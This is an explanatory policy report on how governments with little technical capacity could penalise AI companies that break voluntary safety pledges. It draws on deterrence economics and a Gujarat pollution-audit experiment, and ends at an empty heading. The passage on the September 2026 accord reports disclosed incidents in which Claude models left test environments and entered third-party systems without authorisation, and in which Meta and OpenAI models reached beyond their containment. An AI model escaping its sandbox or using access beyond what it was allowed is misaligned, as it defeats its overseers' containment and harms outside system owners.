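# Sanctions for broken voluntary AI safety commitments when regulators lack technical expertise

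## What AI companies have promised and who could hold them to it

Since 2023, AI companies have made public promises about safety. Many of these companies are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, publish what they learn about the risks and, since September 2026, bring in outside auditors. These promises are voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company about its safety conduct that no law required it to make. Voluntary commitments are a form of soft law, a term for norms such as pledges, codes and guidelines that set expectations but are not legally binding in themselves.

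Companies face no automatic penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. A government that wants to change this has to attach a penalty to the promise and find out whether the company kept it, and the second task is often harder. Suppose a lab has promised to check whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. To judge the quality of that check, a regulator needs biologists and engineers who know how to run one, computers to run it on, and access to the model, preferably before release. A regulator's technical capacity is its own staff, tools and access for judging whether a technical promise was kept, and most governments have very little of it.

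### The pledges of 2023 to early 2026

The first major round came from Washington. In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the sixteen had agreed to:

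- red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outsiders taking part;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-made audio and images so that people can trace their origin;
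- report publicly on what the models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments filled three pages, and their scope changed between signings. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so a company well behind the leaders could build its strongest model yet without being covered. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the signing company's own most advanced one. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments.

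In May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed in Washington. The other seven were Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai of China, and Elon Musk's American company xAI. The most demanding term, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported it, was a promise not to develop or deploy systems whose risks the companies could not sufficiently mitigate. They were to set thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The British government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,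 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Anyone can check whether a company published a document before a given summit, but it takes specialists to judge whether the company set its risk thresholds in the right place or mitigated a danger "sufficiently". The companies that signed the Seoul commitments left much of that judgment to themselves.

The pledges made in New Delhi in February 2026 were narrower. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading global and Indian developers committed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment addresses the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul text. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on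 AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent pledge, and the one with the firmest dates, is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta,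 Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and cited reports that Zuckerberg had drafted the text.

By then, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined the Seoul list after the summit. xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments.

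The accord contains four commitments, which the signatories call layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
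2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, whom the company itself hires, will assess the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and will see to it that the company remedies what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) linked the wording about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into third-party systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them.

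The September text gave no dates. The companies' deadlines came on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The target for the board committee is looser. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

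So a company could meet every deadline before anyone had established whether its controls work. It could have hired an auditor who had not yet audited anything, and adopted very weak minimum standards. Dated steps are still an improvement on most of the 2023 text, because an official who knows nothing about machine learning can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline.

The voluntary AI safety accord signed by top tech firms states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Neither proposal included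 a power to punish companies. The signatories conceded that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

Experts disagreed about how much this matters. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Voluntary commitments have some advantages. A company with no regulator to satisfy can try different ways of reaching a goal, aim at something other than minimising its legal risk, and follow one approach across countries whose laws differ. But it can also do very little. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking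 some of the accord's steps in some form, or had already promised to.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The 2023 round of commitments is old enough to assess, and Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on whether they had kept them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports its safety evaluations. For each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, they searched what the company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024. A company got a 1 if that material showed it had met the indicator, and a 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pairing separately, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

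The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government.

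Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. This promise is among the most important for anyone worried about a stolen model running without safeguards. But companies have a legitimate reason to disclose little about it, since a detailed account of their defences could help an attacker. Several signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

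High scores need the same caution. The sixteen companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and other marks of origin, but eight of them make no audio or image models and so could satisfy most of that commitment by doing nothing. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

It is hard to tell from the scores how much the promises achieved. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier labs, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%, although both groups had more than fifteen months to show results. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the early signatories' existing business. If they are right, companies with high scores would have earned part of them without any pledge, because of the business they were already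 in.

The method's main limit is that it relies only on public evidence from the companies themselves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no signatory had promised to publish proof of what it did. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A government that fined companies for their zeros would risk imposing many sanctions on companies that had kept their commitments.

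The opposite error is also possible. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that Meta also encrypts its platforms end to end, which hides sexual abuse of children from anyone looking for it. Because the commitment did not define what protecting children required, they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it.

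The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 pairings, which Wang and colleagues regard as substantial agreement. They disagreed on the other 117, and the commitments' ambiguous wording was a main cause. Scorers in a research project can settle such cases by discussion, but if a fine were at stake, a company's lawyers could contest each one. The researchers propose writing commitments that name a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, fitting them to what each company does, and requiring public reports, for instance six months after signing.

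### Two kinds of weak capacity

Better wording would help any regulator, but governments lack technical capacity in two different ways. A poor state may have few regulators of any sort. One small office may handle telecoms, data protection and consumer complaints, the courts may be slow, and the state may never have collected a fine from a large foreign company. Such a state cannot test a frontier model, and it might fail to impose a penalty even for an obvious breach.

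A rich state usually has working courts, procurement offices with rules for excluding suppliers, and agencies used to fining large firms. But it has too few people who can test a frontier model, or no right to access the model they would need to test. If someone else supplied a finding it trusted, the state could act on it. A poor state would need both the finding and a penalty simple enough for its institutions to enforce.

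Staff and budgets give a rough measure of how much governments differ in their capacity to oversee AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It is a research body and cannot fine anyone. The European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff that year, including lawyers, economists and administrators. In India, a lower-middle-income country, the cabinet approved about ₹10,370 crore (some $1.25 billion) for a national AI programme in March 2024. About ₹20 crore of this, or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI, the part of the programme under which India later set up its AI Safety Institute. That is roughly $2.5 million over five years, an annual average of less than a hundredth of the British institute's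 budget.

India has established regulators for telecoms, medicines and pollution, but it has spent very little public money on judging AI safety. Its case shows that the two kinds of weakness can overlap.

Funding does not give regulators access to models, either. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with government because they had signed memoranda, also voluntary, that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Nolan put the United States and China's share of global AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90%, so the machines and engineers that other governments' inspectors would want to see are usually outside their jurisdiction. At the New Delhi summit Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised global oversight. Other states will have to work with what they control, mainly their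 purchasing, their courts and the terms on which companies may operate in their markets.

### The parts of a sanction

Any sanction for a broken promise needs five things: a promise specific enough to break, a way to detect the breach, a trigger, a penalty and an appeal. The trigger is a defined event that starts the sanction, such as a missed deadline or a failed audit. The appeal lets a company show that it kept its promise or that the penalty exceeded what the law allows.

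The White House accord has some of these parts and lacks others. For example, a broken promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 would be easy to detect, because the company can name its auditor and a journalist can call the auditor to check. The deadline would also work well as a trigger. But no penalty follows if the company misses it, so there is nothing to appeal against.

The promise that models will not enter technical systems in unintended ways is harder to enforce. The evidence is in the company's own logs, and the public learned of the incidents that preceded the accord largely because companies disclosed them. Nobody has defined how many unintended entries, or how serious an entry, would count as a breach. Adding a penalty now would also lead to a dispute over what "unintended" means. A company may also withdraw a promise before anyone tests it, as Anthropic did in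 February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause.

Governments have four main tools for adding the penalty that voluntary commitments lack. Public naming means publishing which companies kept or broke their commitments, often as a rating. Procurement exclusion, also called debarment, bars a company from selling to a government or another large buyer. A licence condition is a duty attached to permission to operate, and breaching it can lead to a fine, suspension or loss of that permission. A liability trigger is a rule that exposes a company to damages or legal penalties if it breaks a promise.

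## How a penalty deters when breaches are hard to see

A penalty deters a company if the company expects to lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. That depends on the size of the penalty, how often the regulator punishes real breaches, how often it punishes companies that did nothing wrong, and how much of the penalty it collects. A regulator with little technical capacity will have trouble telling whether a company broke its promise, as will a state with weak courts in collecting the penalty.

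### Becker's model

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it applies easily to a company weighing a safety promise against a release date.

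A government can make an offence less attractive by raising the chance of conviction, which takes police, judges and equipment, or by raising the punishment. Raising a fine costs society almost nothing, because the offender's loss is someone else's revenue. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters just as many of them and saves money. By this reasoning, the cheapest policy is to convict almost nobody and fine those few offenders as much as they can pay.

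Large penalties would suit a government without experts, because writing them into law costs much less than hiring people who can evaluate a frontier model. Becker thought a similar temptation explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. Voters and politicians could see what they saved on policing and saw no obvious drawback. But Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. English law at the time prescribed death for many lesser crimes, though the state seldom carried it out.

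### The deterrence condition

Becker's basic model leaves out wrongful sanctions, which are penalties imposed on a company that had kept its commitment. The economist Ivan Png built them into the theory in 1986, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) recount in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. The result fits in one line, using five quantities:

- g is what the company gains by breaking its promise;
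- F is the penalty;
- p is the chance that the regulator punishes a breach;
- q is the chance that it punishes a company that kept its promise;
- s is the share of the penalty that it actually collects.

A company that breaks its promise gains g and expects to pay spF, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the government imposes and collects it. If the regulator never made mistakes, the company would keep its promise whenever spF was at least g.

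With mistakes, a company that keeps its promise also expects to pay something, namely sqF. So keeping the promise is worth −sqF to the company, and breaking it is worth g − spF. The company keeps its promise if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

**s(p − q)F ≥ g**

Deterrence depends on the gap between p, the chance that a company is punished if it breaks its commitment, and q, the chance that it is punished even if it keeps it. A high p deters little if q is nearly as high.

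A hypothetical company would gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter it under each of three regulators.

| Regulator | p | q | Penalty needed if all of it is collected | Penalty needed if a third is collected | What an honest company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely catches breaches, makes no mistakes | 0.1 | 0 | $2 billion | $6 billion | nothing |
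| Catches more breaches, makes many mistakes | 0.3 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $6 billion | $400 million |
| Catches most breaches, makes few mistakes | 0.8 | 0.05 | $267 million | $800 million | $13 million |

The regulator that punishes 30% of breaches needs the same $2 billion penalty as the one that punishes 10%, because it also punishes one in five companies that kept their word. An honest company under that regulator still expects to lose $400 million. It might sensibly decide not to make the promise at all, since the commitment is voluntary.

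Assuming that a government will collect only a third of a penalty is not especially pessimistic, because companies appeal and governments settle. Nigeria, for example, eventually accepted about a third of its record fine on the telecom company MTN.

A regulator can change p and q in two ways. It can demand less evidence before it punishes, which raises both. For example, fining every lab whose published report looks thin would raise q as well as p, because some labs keep details private for security reasons. The regulator can also get better evidence, which raises p and lowers q. Only better evidence reliably widens the gap between them. Becker makes the related point that better detection technology in policing reduces the need for severe punishments.

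The regulator also has to estimate g, but the company knows far better what an early release is worth. Becker's model avoids this problem by basing the fine on harm. If conviction were certain, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching the offender. Companies would then commit only breaches whose value to them exceeded that total. That makes sense for a late transparency report. But if skipping a test could help someone build a biological weapon, the harm could exceed anything the company stood to gain, and the penalty should be large enough to prevent the breach altogether.

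### Do wrongful sanctions really weaken deterrence?

In a laboratory in Milan, Rizzolli and Stanca tested whether punishing the innocent encourages people to offend, first with 48 students. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger, and the fine was also €10. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, students gained nothing by stealing, but 29.2% still stole.

The experimenters then added errors. When half the thieves escaped, students stole in 81.3% of their choices. When every thief and half of the honest students paid, the figure was 86.5%. When a quarter of thieves escaped and a quarter of honest students paid, it was 77.1%. The gap between p and q was 0.5 in all three versions, so the condition predicts roughly the same amount of theft in each, which is close to what happened.

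In a second study, in which 144 other students each made a single choice, wrongful fines weakened deterrence more than missed thieves did. When students risked a wrongful fine, 91.7% stole, against 75.0% when a theft might go unpunished. The difference arose because a wrongful fine left an honest student with nothing, which people who dislike risk try hard to avoid. When Rizzolli and Stanca gave €20 to the students who faced wrongful fines and nothing to those whose thefts might go unpunished, the pattern reversed, with 77.8% of the paid students stealing and 94.4% of the unpaid ones. A large company that can absorb a wrongful fine should therefore care about the two errors roughly equally, while a start-up that could go bankrupt has more to fear from the wrongful fine.

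Henrik Lando, of Copenhagen Business School, doubts that all wrongful convictions have this effect. Someone who decides against robbing a bank does not risk conviction for that robbery, because it never happened. The police might still wrongly arrest them for somebody else's robbery, but that could happen whether or not they rob banks themselves, so the risk gives them no reason to offend.

Whether this objection applies to an AI promise depends on the kind of mistake. If investigators trace a cyberattack to the wrong lab's model, that lab could have suffered the same mistake whether or not it had kept its own promises, so Lando's argument applies. But if a regulator wrongly judges an adequate safety evaluation to be inadequate, it is punishing a breach that never happened, and a company benefits less from doing the evaluation properly. Regulators without technical staff seem especially likely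 to make this second kind of mistake.

### Why very large penalties fail

There are three problems with raising F to make up for a small gap between p and q, although the condition makes this look like an easy remedy.

First, a company cannot pay more than it has. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, start from the result that the best fine can, under certain conditions, equal an offender's entire wealth, because a fine that high lets the government spend as little as possible on detection. They show that when offenders differ in wealth, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders and may be lower than the wealth of most.

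Suppose the invented company can pay at most $1 billion. It will treat a $2 billion fine as a $1 billion fine, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the regulator punishes one breach in ten, the company expects to lose $100 million, which is half of what it gains from the breach. A larger fine would not change this. The gap between p and q must be at least 0.2 before any fine can deter this company. Google could pay $2 billion without much trouble, but a small developer could not, so a fine that deters one signatory may not deter another.

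The second problem is that courts become more cautious about convicting as penalties rise. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, a higher penalty lowers the chance of conviction. Setting the maximum penalty for every offence could therefore encourage offences. Andreoni concluded that penalties should rise with the severity of the offence.

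*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 144 participants in Bonn that paired potential violators with judges. The potential violator could take 2,400 points meant for charity, worth about €4.80. In the uncertain version of the game, an untouched donation had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident. The judge saw only that the money was gone and had to decide whether to fine the potential violator. Those who had taken the money and were fined lost the money as well as paying the fine.

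With a fine of 1,200 points, 78% of violators took the money and 79.4% of judges were willing to punish. Tripling the fine cut the share of violators who took the money to 44%, but it also cut the share of judges willing to punish to 48.5%. Judges were partly reluctant to impose a heavier fine on someone who might be innocent, but the larger reason was that fewer people were stealing, so a missing donation was weaker evidence of theft. By the paper's formula, about 13% of the people whose donation had disappeared were innocent under the low fine, and about 39% under the high one. When donations could not disappear by accident, raising the fine had no significant effect on judges' willingness to punish.

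So the higher fine deterred theft, though less than it would have if judges had kept punishing as often as before. A regulator that cannot tell a careless safety test from a careful one is in a similar position to those judges. As its penalties begin to work, a larger share of the companies it suspects will be innocent, and it will need better evidence to justify the same fine. Feess and colleagues note that the standard of proof also varies, with American civil courts deciding on the balance of the evidence and European ones applying something closer to the criminal standard.

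The third problem is that governments may not want to use a very large penalty even when they can prove a breach. Punishing the company will not undo the breach and may hurt the government or its citizens. For example, a ministry that relies on a lab's model would suffer if it banned that lab. If the company knows this, it will take the threat less seriously.

A heavy fine that a regulator is reluctant to impose can deter less than a smaller one it always imposes. Suppose the earlier regulator that catches most breaches, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.05, threatens a $10 billion fine but would be willing to impose it in only one case out of fifty. Then p falls to 0.016 and q to 0.001, and the threat is worth $150 million, too little to deter a company that gains $200 million from the breach. A $300 million fine that the regulator always imposed would be worth $225 million, which is enough. This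 is one reason for the sanction ladder, a set of penalties that starts mild and grows heavier if the breach continues, which is central to the approach known as responsive regulation.

A fine moves money from the company to the public, whereas excluding a supplier or suspending a licence also hurts customers who wanted the product. Becker found that the more a punishment harms the rest of society, the milder it should be and the more a government should spend on catching offenders. By that reasoning, a government that plans to ban companies from its contracts or its market needs better detection than one that plans to fine them.

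### When the institutions themselves are weak

Economists developed much of the theory of regulation with rich countries in mind. Jean-Jacques Laffont, a French economist who had helped to build that theory, later wrote in *Regulation and Development* that it had given rich countries useful guidance on reforming public services but had ignored the conditions of developing ones. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) surveys the work that followed. It reports that recent infrastructure reforms in developing countries had limited success, often because policymakers relied on theory that did not suit local institutions.

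A government that can afford good lawyers can copy a good law from abroad fairly easily, but enforcing it takes money, technical staff, officials who refuse bribes and a regulator with some bargaining power. *Enforcement, Regulation and Development* (Laffont, 2003) reviews failures to enforce regulatory contracts in Africa, then models a regulator that either forces a company to honour its contract or ends up renegotiating it. The more the regulator spends on enforcement, the less likely renegotiation becomes, but it chooses to spend less where corruption is more likely. In both the model and Laffont's data, spending on enforcement first rises and then falls as a country develops.

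In the deterrence condition, renegotiation reduces s. If a regulator collects the full fine one time in five and otherwise settles for a sixth of it, s is one third, and every penalty in the table has to be three times as large. A larger penalty could also make matters worse by giving the company more reason to pay for lawyers, lobbying or bribes. Laffont's model treats enforcement as a government expense, which suggests that a poor state should look for penalties that are cheap to enforce. Withholding a payment it already owes the company, for instance, is easier than collecting a fine from a head office abroad.

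Bribery can also lower p, when an official takes money to overlook a breach, and raise q, when an official threatens an honest company with a false finding to extract a payment. A higher q gives companies less reason to keep the promise. The risk of bribery is another argument for simple triggers, such as missed deadlines.

### Do companies calculate like this?

The theory requires only that people respond to incentives in roughly the right direction. Becker said it does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, so it could apply to companies even though few boards will estimate p and q. Readers may reasonably doubt that it describes how companies behave, but the Bonn participants did respond in roughly the right direction. In the uncertain version of the game, judges guessed that, on average, 6.8 of twelve violators would take the money with the low fine and 4.6 with the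 high one. The true figures were 9.3 and 5.3, so the judges underestimated theft but correctly expected the higher fine to reduce it.

People may still weigh the chance of punishment differently from its size. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which offenders generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. Feess and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Lana Friesen that found the opposite. Participants chose between paying to comply with a regulation and ignoring it at the risk of an inspection and a fine. This choice looks more like a company's decision than a robbery does, so it would be unwise to assume that the chance of punishment always matters more than its size.

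Norms matter too. In the Milan experiment, when half the thieves escaped, stealing could not leave anyone worse off, because a thief finished with either €10 or €20 and an honest student always finished with €10. A quarter of the students in the second study still declined to steal. Feess and colleagues allow for this in their model by giving each person an intrinsic cost, m, of breaking the law or a social norm. The condition then becomes s(p − q)F + m ≥ g. If the invented company's managers would give up $50 million to avoid breaking their word, the $2 billion fine in the first row of the table could fall to $1.5 billion.

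A damaged reputation also costs money, since customers, investors or staff may leave a company that breaks its word. But they can react only to breaches they hear about, and they may believe false accusations. The deterrent effect of reputation therefore depends on the gap between p and q, as that of a fine does. A manager's own reluctance to break a promise deters breaches even when nobody would find out.

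A penalty can weaken that reluctance. Feess and colleagues cite two experiments in which small sanctions deterred people less than no sanctions at all, possibly because the participants stopped treating good behaviour as a matter of conscience. If the regulator in the first row of the table announced a $300 million fine, the expected cost of a breach would rise by only $30 million. If the fine also led managers to see the promise as another business expense, and so removed the $50 million, the company would be more likely to break its promise than before. These experiments involved individuals playing for small sums, and nobody knows how far the effect applies to companies, but they are still a reason to be wary of token fines.

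Managers may also not pay attention to the penalty. Participants in the experiments knew the fine and the rules before they chose, but an engineer hurrying to release a model may not know that the company made a promise, let alone the penalty for breaking it. Raising the penalty will not help if nobody involved in the decision has heard of it. A regulator could instead send a warning before each deadline and require a named executive to sign off on each commitment. The board committees in the White House accord might also help, since directors who receive the auditors' reports will find it harder to say that they did not know.

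## How a regulator without experts can detect a breach

A regulator can detect some broken promises, such as a missed publication date, without knowing anything about machine learning. For other breaches, the evidence exists only inside the company, and even specialists with full access to the model would find a few hard to establish.

### What it takes to see a breach

The table sorts breaches by the evidence a regulator would need.

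| Breach | Example | Evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed date or unpublished document | The company has not hired an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | An announcement, or the lack of one | A clerk |
| Skipped process | No outsiders took part in red-teaming the model | Contracts, test logs, emails, staff | An investigator who can demand records, or an insider |
| Unsafe model | The company released a model without sufficiently mitigating its risks | Tests of the model | Specialists with access to it |

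A clerk can check whether a company met a deadline and will rarely accuse one wrongly. In the deterrence condition, p is then close to 1 and q close to 0, so even a modest penalty can work if the government collects it. But the promises that are easiest to check tend to be the least directly related to the harm, since a company can meet a deadline by publishing a safety framework with no substance.

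Investigating whether a company skipped a process takes legal powers more than expertise. An official who cannot judge a red-teaming exercise can still ask when it took place, who took part and where they recorded the results. If the company has no answers, it probably skipped the exercise. If the company produces a log, the official still won't know how hard the testers tried.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. A government that cannot do this itself can rewrite voluntary commitments so that more breaches show up as missing documents. It can also have outsiders do the testing, if it can give them good reasons to report honestly.

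### Rewriting a promise as a trigger

Under the White House accord, each company promised that an independent external auditor or evaluator would assess its safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The December deadlines did not close it because they cover only hiring the auditor.

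A version that a clerk could enforce might read:

> By 30 June 2027, the company will send the government a report signed by its external auditor. The report will list the models and controls that the auditor examined, anything the auditor left out, and every serious problem found. The auditor will declare all income from the company over the past three years and any part it played in designing the controls. Within 60 days, the company will publish a deadline for fixing each problem.

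This wording creates several triggers, including a late report or a missing signature, list of exclusions or repair deadline. An official can check each with a yes-or-no question, and a company would struggle to dispute the answer in court. The declaration of income addresses one of Desai's examples, in which the firm that evaluates a developer's controls also helped to design them.

A clerk cannot tell from an audit report whether the auditor did the work or told the truth, because a dishonest report can have all the right signatures and headings. Environmental regulators in India had this problem for years, and economists tested a remedy there.

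### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the board's inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor would visit in three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send the results to the board.

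Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the board recertified their teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Still, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

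Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. For the 233 plants, they made four changes over 2009 and 2010:

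1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Such an unannounced repeat measurement, which tests whether an auditor reported truthfully, is a backcheck. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
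4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%, so the audits had revealed at most one violator in eight. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

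Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, with auditors reporting 39% of the plants in the new system as just below the particulate limit, while backchecks found 14% in that range.

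Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

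More surprisingly, legal compliance did not rise significantly. About 57% of readings at the comparison plants were within the limits, and the share was less than three percentage points higher under the new system. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which cut their pollution but stayed above the limit. The board's pattern of punishment probably explains this. It threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters.

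Gujarat's audits depended on a regulator that already punished plants. About a tenth of them had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. A government that copied the audits without attaching penalties to the findings would have little reason to expect the same response.

The experiment also shows that a breach that a clerk can spot may still go unpunished. Plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and disconnection, yet around 30% submitted nothing in a given year. Some had closed or no longer fell under the rules, and some disputed that the rules had ever applied to them, but others took the risk. A rule that treats a missing document as a breach needs an undisputed list of who must file. That list should be easy to draw up for the White House accord, which has six signatories.

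### What the experiment leaves open

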